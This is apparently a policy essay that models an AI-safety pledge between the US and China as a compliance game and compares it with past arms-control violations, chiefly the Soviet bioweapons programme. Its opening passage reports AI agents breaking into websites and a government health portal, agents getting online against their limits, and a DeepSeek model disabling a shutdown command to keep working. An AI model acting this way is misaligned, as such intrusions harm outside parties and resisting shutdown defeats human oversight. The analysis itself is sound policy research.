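Accidents in 2026 gave some evidence that one developer's mistakes can harm outsiders. In July, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI did not know until Hugging Face alerted it, and that Anthropic's agents were involved in a similar incident. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reports. The Australian case is the clearer example of harm crossing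 a border, because Hugging Face is based in New York.

Chinese developers have had problems too. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), an AFP report, describes a fleet of agents linked to Tencent that sought information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior" but said it had found no deliberate targeting, and traced the activity to its evaluations of other developers' models. American security companies say that Moonshot's Kimi models have also found ways to get online when they should not have. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Chinese laboratories are afraid to reveal anything that could hurt their reputation, so the public record probably understates their accidents.

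These incidents were far from catastrophic. Public accounts describe intrusions into websites and data, with no deaths or lasting damage to infrastructure. Chan expects the planned US-China incident channel to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. None of the incidents is reported to have done that much damage. A catastrophic loss of control would also require an AI that people could not shut down. In tests by Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, a small DeepSeek model sometimes disabled a shutdown command to keep working. The testers had given it no clear instructions about how to respond to the command, and they found it clearly safer than earlier DeepSeek models.

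The Australian breach also fits poorly with the view that cheating harms the cheater. An American company's agent reached an Australian government system, so the most direct harm fell outside the United States. This is evidence for *e*, whereas a cheater's restraint depends on *h*.

Accidents at several developers suggest that more projects mean more accidents, at least of this size. They are weaker evidence that the risks of catastrophe add up across projects, because similar misbehavior by agents at different companies may have a common cause.

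A secret project has one more reason to fear an agent's escape from its hidden data centre, because the escape could alert the rival government to the broken pledge, much as Hugging Face's discovery alerted OpenAI to what its own agents had done. But a victim might have trouble tracing an agent to a project it didn't know existed.

Abraham and colleagues suggest that recklessness could also be self-defeating because minor accidents might cause a public backlash that stalls development and shrinks the advantage of racing. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down after their incidents. A secret government project has no customers or public to worry about, so it would escape most of this pressure unless the accident exposed it.

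### Leaders who would race anyway

A danger deters a leader only as far as he believes in it, and he can underestimate it in several ways. When each racer adds 20 points of harm, complying is always better. But a leader who thinks his own engineers can halve the danger of their project expects it to add only 10 points of harm, less than the 16-point advantage from racing, so he is back in a prisoner's dilemma.

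A leader may also discount a disaster that comes later. If the prize arrives at once and the disaster ten years later, a leader who discounts the future by 5 percent a year will count 20 points of harm as about 12, less than the 16-point gain. A leader who expects to have left office by then may discount the harm even more.

A leader's fear of losing can outweigh a danger he takes seriously. If he considers defeat as bad as victory is good, so that finishing second is worth −100 instead of 20, the advantage of racing rises from 16 points to 40. Each racer still adds 20 points of harm, so he gains 20 by cheating a complying rival and loses 20 by complying with a cheater.

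In *The Suicide Region*, Tan tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up AI development although both acknowledge that it might cause a global catastrophe. The usual theory of investment under uncertainty predicts that they would delay, because waiting lets an investor learn more before committing. Tan instead models the race as a contest to move first, in which the players' own choices affect the existential risk they face.

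American leaders often talk as if second place were the greater danger. Trump told CBS in November that he did not mind guardrails but did not want to put the United States in "a deep second position", AFP reports. Anthropic, which warns more about AI's dangers than most companies, agrees that leading is important. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, said in September that "you cannot do safety from second place", according to the Los Angeles Times.

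### What the two governments say they fear

Xi Jinping has spoken about control of AI more directly than Trump has. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control", according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech was his first known reference to "loss of control" (失控) over AI specifically. She is not sure he means what Western safety researchers mean by it, since Chinese officials also use "control" for political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group sees a real change of posture, because Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of their remarks. She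 does not yet know whether action will follow.

China's security minister, Chen Yixin, published a long warning about AI in September. The Los Angeles Times presented it as a warning about runaway AI, but other accounts differ. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says Chen mainly fears that adversaries will use AI against the Communist Party through disinformation, espionage and cyberattacks. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a New York Times article in Spanish, contrasts his concerns with American warnings about AI escaping human control. In it, the law professor Henry Gao says Beijing sees AI safety in terms of rivalry and will never trade political security for an international agreement.

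The two fears have opposite effects on a government's payoffs. If Chinese leaders fear that their own AI will escape, *h* is high and they have a reason to hold back even if America cheats. If they fear that Americans will use better AI against the Party, being second looks worse, so complying alone looks more dangerous. Chen's article is better evidence of the second fear than of the first.

Trump has been less consistent. In September he called the growing concern about AI's dangers a "hoax". At the Shenzhen summit two months later, he described the technology as almost completely good but said "we have to watch it", VOA reports. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was blunter, writing in November that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

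Beijing has gone beyond speeches, and its draft export controls show that its officials have loss of control in mind. On 16 October it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, and its commerce ministry said one purpose was to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The list is still a draft, but companies must already register exports of these technologies, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, reports that the draft would ban the export of AI that is highly capable of attacking computers, escaping from test environments and copying itself.

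However, an export ban doesn't stop Chinese companies from building these systems at home, where an escape would endanger China first. ChinaTalk also notes that Beijing has recently used its export list mainly for technologies that give it leverage over other countries. Rules on development would be stronger evidence that Beijing fears an escape. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which summarises other outlets' reporting, says that China is preparing such rules, partly because AI might escape human control, but gives no timetable.

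The US government has also acted mainly on finished models. The Los Angeles Times reports that the most advanced models alarmed parts of the Trump administration, which reversed course over the summer and backed a loose federal framework for releasing them. Neither government has yet slowed the training of its country's best models out of fear of losing control. OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed training for that reason, but their executives don't decide whether the United States keeps a pledge.

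Even a government that deeply fears losing control of AI might not want a treaty. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing would certainly dislike an uncontrollable AI, but that it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wants a negotiated solution, especially while it believes it is behind. Beijing could instead restrain its own developers and stay free to change course.

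## What the secret Soviet bioweapons programme cost the states that complied

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or keeping biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped write it, then violated it until the Soviet state dissolved. The R Street Institute cites the case as evidence that a state breaking an agreement "gains a distinct edge" over those that comply. Enough is now known about the Soviet programme to ask what that edge was, and how much of the other side's loss came from complying.

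### From Nixon's renunciation to Yeltsin's admission

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. The country destroyed its stockpile in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had already given up its own programme, proposed a treaty. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), American and Soviet negotiators cut on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore took effect in March 1975 without inspectors.

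The Soviet leadership had already decided to cheat. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, it approved a massive expansion of a weapons programme that dated from 1928. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded in 1973 that also made medicines and veterinary products. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, estimates that the programme employed about 65,000 people, of whom some 30,000 worked for Biopreparat. They were spread over 40 to 50 facilities. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev approved a five-year plan costing a billion dollars. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the Soviet programme "by far the largest and most sophisticated such program" in history.

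These figures rest heavily on the accounts of people who worked in the programme, and the official documents are still secret. One of these people is Alibek, who wrote *Biohazard* and was Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992. Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed many others for their history of the programme. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) warns that even Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions.

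The first strong clue came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a violation but could not prove it.

Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major research institute in the programme, defected to Britain and described it. (Leitenberg dates his defection to late October 1989, Zilinskas to March of that year.) In March 1990 the American and British governments asked Moscow to stop. By Leitenberg's count, their leaders and senior officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev denied the programme existed, although Politburo records show he knew about it.

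Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and promised to close the programme, but he left the military officials who ran it in their posts. Alibek defected to the United States the same year. After further defections, the American and British governments said in September that the work was continuing. Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to visits, then dragged out talks over the terms of the visits until the talks ended in 1996. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have again claimed that all the Soviet work was defensive.

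The detection lag was thus about fourteen years after the Convention took effect, and detection changed little for at least two years after that. Iklé had predicted this kind of difficulty. The Convention lets a party withdraw on three months' notice, so the United States could have withdrawn and rebuilt its arsenal. It chose not to, which suggests that American leaders did not think their country was worse off for lacking biological weapons. This evidence is weaker because the Cold War was ending at the time, which would have made rearming politically damaging.

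### Where the danger fell

Soviet biological weapons could not reach most of the United States. The military had built them for medium bombers, which could reach Alaska but no farther, and Leitenberg found no evidence for the intercontinental missile warheads that others had reported. The likely targets were Europe, NATO's forces there, and China. The violation endangered Britain, which had proposed the treaty and complied with it, more than it endangered the United States.

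Zilinskas judges that all the NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for an attack. If they had known about Biopreparat in 1975, they could have spent the next fourteen years on vaccines, protective equipment and disease surveillance, all of which the Convention permits. Missing that preparation was probably their largest loss, and it happened because they did not know that Moscow was cheating. A state that had kept its own weapons but did not know about the Soviet ones would have been just as unprepared.

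After 1991, Western governments feared that unpaid Soviet scientists would sell their knowledge. American and European programmes helped convert Biopreparat's sites to civilian work, which also gave outsiders access to them. Leitenberg concludes that there was "virtually no proliferation". The main consequences for the complying states were therefore spending on prevention and continuing uncertainty about three military laboratories that have never opened to outsiders.

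### Would a secret American programme have helped?

Estimating exposure requires a comparison with a case in which the United States also signed the Convention and cheated. The Soviet programme would still have existed in that case, so the estimate depends on what a hidden American programme would have changed.

| What the complying states lacked | Would a secret American arsenal have supplied it? |
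|---|---|
| A way to retaliate | Yes, but the United States already had nuclear and chemical weapons |
| Good defences | Partly, though legal defensive research could do the same |
| Early warning | No |
| Security against the spread of Soviet expertise after 1991 | No, and American expertise could have spread too |

The strongest argument that the United States should have cheated too comes from the possibility of a limited war in Europe. Zilinskas thinks Soviet forces might have used biological weapons against bases far from cities, hoping that NATO would not respond with nuclear weapons. An American president might then have wanted a less drastic way to retaliate, which a secret biological arsenal could have provided. But that arsenal could not have deterred the attack, because Moscow would not have known about it. Zilinskas notes that Moscow also gave up the deterrent value of its own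 weapons by hiding them. Even the threat of such an attack is uncertain, because he had to reconstruct the Soviet war plans from the opinions of scientists who had never seen them.

Biological weapons are also hard to use. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus argue that states have struggled to find effective military uses for them, and that being associated with them is politically damaging (summarised in Center for Global Security Research, 2026). Both sides therefore have less to gain from cheating.

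Continuing the American programme might even have helped the Soviet one by giving Soviet scientists more to copy. Leitenberg found that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969, and that the Soviet Union apparently copied technical details that the Pentagon had carelessly published.

They would also have had a better excuse. The KGB told scientists in the programme that the United States was still developing biological weapons. When a Soviet delegation toured the former American facilities in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial. American agencies had made matters worse with a deception campaign in which a double agent continued to tell the Soviet side after November 1969 that a covert American programme existed. The messages stopped only in mid-1971.

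Leitenberg concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), the history he wrote with Zilinskas suggests that the deception may still have led Moscow to expand its work on anthrax. Both could be true, since a government's reasons for cheating may differ from its reasons for cheating on a larger scale.

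American exposure was therefore probably close to zero, and may have been negative. Betrayal loss was much larger, especially for Europe, because there would have been no threat at all if Moscow had kept the Convention. R Street is right that Moscow acquired a weapon that NATO was badly prepared for. But an illegal NATO programme would have removed little of this advantage, so it doesn't follow that NATO's compliance caused it. No war tested any of this, however, and a war could have made the Soviet advantage look far more important.

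### What Moscow got for it

The Soviet Union gained little identifiable benefit from the programme. It could not use a secret arsenal to win concessions, and the accident at Sverdlovsk killed its own citizens. In the late 1960s, some officials in its defence ministry had considered the programme ineffective, and unnecessary given the country's many nuclear weapons.

Zilinskas credits much of the revival to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering. Several former colleagues said he had no personal interest in weapons but knew the leadership would pay for them more readily than for medicines. Generals who wanted any technology the Americans might have were easy to persuade. According to Smithson, Biopreparat's director saw biological weapons as a surprise advantage that cost very little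 compared with other arms.

So a government may break a pledge even when keeping it would serve the country, because the breach benefits a ministry, an army or an ambitious scientist. Calculations of a rival's temptation to cheat, T − R, usually leave this out because they treat the state as a single actor. A complying state that wants to be safe should therefore give more weight to its own exposure than to arguments that its rival has no good reason to defect.

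### A pledge about models instead of weapons

Suppose the United States and China each promised to stop AI developers from releasing models that substantially help people make biological weapons. Breaking this promise would be quite different from what the Soviet Union did, which was to make weapons for itself and try to keep them under its own control. A government that let its companies release dangerous models would gain some extra sales but no weapon, and it would give the same help to every terrorist who can use the models, including those who want to attack its own cities.

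Let *c* be what a state gives up by keeping the pledge, such as lost sales, the cost of safeguards and the time of biologists whose legitimate questions go unanswered. Let *h*₁ be the expected harm to each country if one of them allows such releases, and *h*₂ the harm if both do. Each country suffers from the other's breach because an epidemic can cross any border. The payoffs are then

T = −*h*₁

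R = −*c*

P = −*h*₂

S = −*c* − *h*₁

and the two losses are

P − S = *c* − (*h*₂ − *h*₁)

R − S = *h*₁

Exposure has the same form as in the RAND model with a shared danger, but the cost of complying, *c*, replaces the 16 points of lost ground. As long as a second source of dangerous models does not make anyone safer, exposure cannot exceed *c*.

The table uses an invented cost of 1 and an invented harm of 10 from the first source:

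| | Second source adds 5 | Second source adds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| T (breaks the pledge alone) | −10 | −10 |
| R (both comply) | −1 | −1 |
| P (both break it) | −15 | −10.5 |
| S (complies alone) | −11 | −11 |
| Exposure (P − S) | −4 | 0.5 |
| Betrayal loss (R − S) | 10 | 10 |

The second column represents a world in which one freely available model already gives terrorists nearly everything they need. A state that keeps the pledge while its rival breaks it then brings about little benefit, and ends up half a point worse off than if it had cheated too. It should still comply if it thinks there is more than about a 5 percent chance that its rival will comply. In both columns the state loses 10 points when its rival breaks the pledge, and cheating in return doesn't reduce that loss.

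The argument depends on *c* being small. It probably is small for a company that sells access to a model on its own computers, because the company can refuse a narrow range of requests and still sell everything else. Keeping *c* small is harder with open-weight models, because users who download them can remove the safeguards. Unless developers learn to keep the dangerous knowledge out of such models, complying may mean not publishing the most capable ones. China would lose more from that than the United States would. If it raised China's *c* to 8, China would need to be at least 60 percent confident of American compliance in the first column and 79 percent in the second.

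A badly written pledge could raise *c* for everyone. If it stopped hospitals, vaccine makers and government laboratories from using capable models, a complying state would have weaker defences against the attacks it feared. A sensible pledge would let approved researchers use unrestricted models for defensive work, much as the Convention leaves room for defensive research.

This exemption could make cheating harder to detect. Smithson describes how Soviet scientists learned the programme's purpose in stages, and at the second stage were told that their research was only for defence. A government could describe weapons work on an unrestricted model in the same way, and outsiders would find it hard to disprove. But a complying state needs its defences most when its rival is cheating. A treaty that required it to give them up to make inspection easier would recreate the gap that NATO had in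 the 1980s.

A breach through public releases would also be much easier to notice than Biopreparat was, since either side can test the other's open-weight models. Neither side can run such tests on models that the other government keeps for its own laboratories.

### How much the models help a beginner

The size of *h*₁ depends on whether AI makes people better at laboratory work, and an AI's ability to answer biology exam questions does not establish that it does. The largest public experiment on this is the randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All could use the internet, and a random half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that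 normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main measure was whether a participant finished the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

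The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis devised after the trial, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

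That range makes a large difference to the value of the pledge. Suppose, for illustration, that without AI there is a 1 percent chance of a successful biological attack in the next ten years, and that an attack would do 1,000 points of harm. If AI multiplied the chance by 1.4, it would add 4 points of expected harm, four times the loss from the pledge in the table. A factor of 2.62 would add 16. But if the chance without AI were only 0.1 percent, a factor of 1.4 would add 0.4 points, less than the loss from the pledge. The trial cannot settle which example is closer to the truth, because a success rate for one laboratory task is not the probability of an attack. A real attacker would also have to find materials, equip a laboratory and combine the steps, none of which the participants had to do.

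Models have also improved since the trial. The newest ones it used were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and participants had them only for the last weeks. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, and they mention newer biology tools that make fewer errors. But participants often had trouble with manual work and with judging things by eye, and a model that knows more biology won't necessarily help with those.

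The trial tested beginners. Trained scientists may gain more from a model because they can spot its mistakes and ask it better questions. This matters most for a state programme, which would employ thousands of trained scientists.

### Suspicions about Russia and China

American officials believe at least one such programme still exists. A bill in the U.S. Congress quotes the State Department's 2021 finding that Russia "maintains an offensive BW [biological weapons] program". According to The Washington Times (2025), the department said in its April 2025 compliance report that the Russian programme had "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one and that Russia was extensively modernising its old facilities.

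The accusation against China is weaker. The department said that research at Chinese military medical institutions "raises concern" about compliance, but it did not find a violation. It also said that China's annual declarations had left out two military laboratories and its work on marine toxins, and that nobody had verified the end of an older offensive programme, which it said ran from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s. The previous year's report, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*, referred to "possible development of toxins for military purposes". The Washington Times wrote that China was using AI in suspected weapons research, but it quotes the report as saying only that China "probably is capable of using" publicly available AI tools for this.

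These are one government's assessments of its rivals, and the Convention provides no inspectors to check them. Beijing cannot check American laboratories either. Zilinskas reports that the Soviet argument of the 1970s, that Washington had merely moved its weapons research into universities and companies, is still used under Putin. If an American AI company gave selected biologists access to an unrestricted model, a suspicious Chinese official could likewise suspect the company of doing weapons research for Washington.

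A pledge on public releases would not stop a government that wanted biological weapons. Its scientists could use unreleased models, and the Convention already forbids developing such weapons. If the American suspicions are correct, the United States has more reason to continue its defensive research, but it would gain nothing by letting its companies sell the same help to everyone else.

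## What other arms control violations cost the states that complied

The Soviet Union gained little from Biopreparat, partly because biological weapons are hard to use. States have also cheated on limits for warships, armies, radars and missiles, which have clearer military uses. Historians know enough about four such cases to compare what the violators gained with what the complying states lost:

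| Case | What the violator gained | How long it hid the violation | What the complying states gave up | Did they recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized Japanese and German warships | Ships roughly 10 to 30 percent over their agreed or declared size | In full, until after the Second World War | Tonnage and, for the United States, fortified Pacific bases | Yes, during the war |
| German rearmament, 1920–1935 | Trained people, weapon designs and prototypes | Britain and France knew of much of it by 1926 | Nothing comparable | Not before Germany had conquered France |
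| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | A radar that never operated | A year or two | Most missile defences | Yes, the Soviet Union tore it down |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | Several battalions of missiles | About six years from the public, less from American intelligence | Land-based missiles of the same range | Partly, after leaving the treaty |

### Oversized warships and an open exit

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the five main naval powers and capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons. A 1930 treaty also limited the total tonnage of each navy's cruisers. The limits listed in EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* add up to 323,500 tons for the United States and 208,850 for Japan.

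Japan broke the limit on individual ships. Its naval staff knowingly approved additions that took the Myoko-class cruisers over 10,000 tons, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The Nachi, the first to enter service, displaced about 11,250 tons, but Japan reported only the design figure. The four Mogami-class cruisers of the 1930s displaced about 11,000 tons each, although Japan declared 8,500. If the four Myokos were as heavy as the Nachi, Japan hid about 15,000 tons across the two classes. That would have raised its cruiser force from 65 to 69 percent of the American allowance.

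Some of this extra weight gave Japan little advantage, because trials and a typhoon in 1935 exposed weak hulls in the Mogamis that the navy had to strengthen. The United States also had a legal response in its Brooklyn class, which it designed specifically to counter the Mogamis, according to Military Wiki.

*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) reports that in 1929 Germany started building three "pocket battleships" that exceeded the tonnage it had accepted at Versailles. One of them, the Graf Spee, was about 2,300 tons over its 10,000-ton limit. In December 1939 three smaller cruisers damaged it, and its captain, believing a stronger force was waiting, sank his own ship. Japanese cruisers did win a lopsided victory off Savo Island in 1942, but mainly because of their night training and long-range torpedoes, which the treaties did not limit.

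Complying with the Washington treaty probably hurt the United States more than Japan's hidden tonnage did. The United States had promised not to strengthen its fortifications on Guam or in the Philippines, and Japan captured both in the first six months of the Pacific war. But that promise lapsed at the end of 1936, and in February 1939 the House of Representatives still refused to pay for harbour works on Guam. Congress had also failed for years to fund all the ships the treaties allowed, until it passed a law in 1934 to build up to the limits. These losses came from domestic politics rather than from Japan's cheating.

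The R Street Institute's other warning is Japan's open exit from the treaty, which gave its rivals more time than a secret breach would have. Japan renounced the treaty on 29 December 1934, according to EBSCO, and had to give two years' notice. It started building the giant battleship Yamato in November 1937, a week after the United States began its own first new battleship, the North Carolina. But the American ship was only about half the size, and shipyards could not make up lost years quickly. In July 1940 Congress approved expanding the navy by about 70 percent, but most of the large ships did not arrive until 1943 or later.

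### German rearmament under Versailles

The Versailles Treaty of 1919 differs from an AI pledge because the victors imposed it on Germany and accepted no comparable limits. It cut the German army to 100,000 men, banned tanks, heavy artillery, military aircraft and submarines, and let Allied inspectors go anywhere as often as they liked. But a German liaison committee usually learned of surprise inspections in advance, and for most of 1923 Germany refused to admit French and Belgian inspectors at all.

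This obstruction hid the German army's preparations to expand. From 1925, the arms manufacturer Krupp developed tanks that it called tractors. Nearly 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret base at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union. German engineers designed submarines for foreign navies, and by 1934 the parts for 12 submarines were in Kiel, waiting to be assembled. Krupp was due to deliver 750 tanks by March 1935, when Hitler renounced the limits and announced an army of 500,000 men. Koch and colleagues judge that no single violation of the 1920s had a dramatic military effect, but that together the violations laid the foundation for Hitler's rearmament.

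Secrecy explains only part of what the Allies lost. In December 1924 their inspectors reported that Germany had rebuilt its general staff, was training volunteers and held too many weapons. Britain and France still withdrew from the northern Rhineland just over a year later, and they disbanded the inspectorate in early 1927. A month before it was disbanded, Philipp Scheidemann, a former German head of government, described the violations to the German parliament. The Allies had long known everything in his speech except Germany's cooperation with the Soviet Union.

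The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's arms but left Britain and France free to arm, so none of their losses from Germany's secret rearmament came from keeping a matching promise. British planners chose to assume from 1919 to 1932 that no major war would come for ten years, and many in Britain thought the treaty too harsh to enforce.

The Allies still had a good chance to respond in March 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, which the treaty had demilitarised. Koch and colleagues write that historians agree French or British military action would have succeeded quickly. France would act only if Britain joined, and Britain would not. Both also greatly overestimated German strength, because Hitler had switched from hiding his weapons to exaggerating them. This failure to respond, the kind Iklé later warned about, harmed the Allies far more than the years of concealment.

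### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against nuclear missiles. New early-warning radars had to stand on a country's borders and face outward, because a large radar deep inside the country could also help guide interceptors. Such a radar took the Soviet Union five to seven years to build and was too big to hide. If one side built an illegal radar, the other would therefore have years of warning that a national missile defence might follow.

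In July 1983 American intelligence found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, probably a year or two after work began. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, but in December 1986 a Soviet official wrote in an internal note, now published by George Washington University, that the radar contradicted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

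Americans disagreed about how much the Krasnoyarsk radar mattered. In 1985 the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* warned that it could direct missile defences for much of Soviet Asia from 1987. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar*, it might help protect some Soviet missiles but could not protect cities. The CIA concluded in 1986 that it was mainly for early warning and closed the last gap in Soviet coverage. Soviet officials later said that a legal site in the far north would have meant building on permafrost. Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze told his American counterpart in 1989 that they had chosen Krasnoyarsk for convenience and to save money, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019).

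The less alarming view was probably right, because one more radar would not have made up for the weaknesses in Soviet defences. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) System* cites Pentagon assessments from 1988 and 1989 that Soviet missile defence technology was about ten years behind America's and that an attacker could overwhelm the 100 interceptors around Moscow.

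The United States also gave up little by complying. The treaty allowed it one defended site, which became fully operational in North Dakota on 1 October 1975. The next day, Congress voted to close it. Since the United States did not want the defences it was allowed, it could hardly have gained much from illegal ones. The treaty constrained the United States more after 1983, when President Reagan proposed a defence based partly in space, but that technology was many years from use.

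The Soviet Union also accused the United States of violations, saying that new American radars in Greenland and Britain were illegal because they were not on the edge of American territory. It offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped work on those radars. The United States replied that it was only modernising radars that the treaty allowed to remain. It insisted that the Soviet Union dismantle Krasnoyarsk, and from 1988 said it would not conclude a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons while the radar stood. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported the following May that work had begun.

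An American memo on the terms, published by the State Department, required that the site lose its early-warning capability and that the Soviet Union lose the head start it had gained in building such a radar. The United States thus wanted to regain its warning time as well as end the violation.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspections ended on schedule in May 2001 (The Foreign Service Journal, 2020). Russia later developed a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, which NATO calls the SSC-8.

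Roll Call's *Hill Wants Answers on Russia's Fielding of New Missiles* (2017) says American officials learned of the tests in 2008, while The Foreign Service Journal says they learned of them after 2010. Both may be right, because the tests were hard to interpret. American intelligence explained in 2018 that Russia first fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, and only the two kinds of test together showed that the weapon was banned.

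The Obama administration began raising the suspected INF Treaty violation with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in July 2014. Russia denied any violation, and a formal meeting in November 2016 made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. By February 2017 Russia had deployed a battalion armed with the missile. Hot Air's *Russia has violated INF Treaty by deploying missile, U.S. general tells Congress* (2017), citing the New York Times, says a typical battalion has four launchers with six missiles each, or 24 in total. Russia eventually armed several battalions with the missile.

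On 8 March 2017 General Paul Selva, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the House Armed Services Committee that Russia's 9M729 missile "presents a risk to most of our facilities in Europe". He believed Russia had deployed it deliberately to threaten NATO, and PBS's *Russia has deployed banned missile, U.S. general says* (2017) reports that he saw no sign that Russia would return to compliance. That July he told a Senate committee that the missiles gave Russia no advantage in Europe, given where they were. The two statements are compatible. Russia could already threaten the same bases with missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty did not limit, so the 9M729 added to an existing danger.

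The United States also kept its own sea- and air-launched missiles, which limited what it lost by complying. It left the treaty on 2 August 2019 and tested a land-based cruise missile 16 days later, but its army did not receive its first battery of such weapons until late 2022. The U.S. government caused part of the delay in responding. One speaker at a Senate hearing complained that it had kept the violations classified for a time.

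China never belonged to the INF Treaty, and its missiles were another reason for the United States to leave. In April 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 percent of China's land-based missile force would violate the treaty if China joined it. Anderson and Nelson (2019) argue that the treaty could not adapt to changes such as the growing role of such missiles elsewhere in the world. The United States would have faced the Chinese missiles even if Russia had complied, so Russian cheating did not cause that threat. A bilateral AI pledge could have the same weakness if a third country kept training AI models.

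### When a violation matters

Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, offered a standard for judging such cases when the Senate was considering the INF Treaty in 1988. He considered verification effective if the United States would discover a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit, even if inspectors did not catch every breach.

The standard compares two lengths of time. Let *D* be the detection lag, *A* the time a government takes to decide what to do, and *B* the time its countermeasure takes to work. Let *V* be the time the violator needs, from the start of the violation, to gain a significant advantage. Verification is effective if

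*D* + *A* + *B* < *V*

A complying state that meets this condition keeps S close to P, since it can respond before the difference becomes dangerous. At Krasnoyarsk, *D* was at most about two years, and the Soviet Union would have needed many more years to build a national defence around the radar, so the United States could safely spend six years arguing about it. Under Versailles, *D* was often short, but *A* was so long that Germany rearmed anyway.

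*Verification*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, supports Nitze's distinction. It concludes that verification deters militarily significant secret violations but does little to stop a state from stretching a limit slightly or exploiting an ambiguous rule. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* objects that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant and that verification had not deterred them. It counts missile-tracking radars among the most serious examples, though later evidence on Krasnoyarsk weakens that claim.

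German rearmament is the basis for a better objection, because each violation of the 1920s looked minor and a government that waited for a significant one would have waited too long. Tolerating violations may also encourage more of them. Kaplow (2013) tested this idea on violations of nuclear nonproliferation rules and found strong evidence that an institution's track record affects whether states comply. A complying state may therefore have reason to object to a small breach even if the breach itself does it no harm.

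### What studies of many treaties can show

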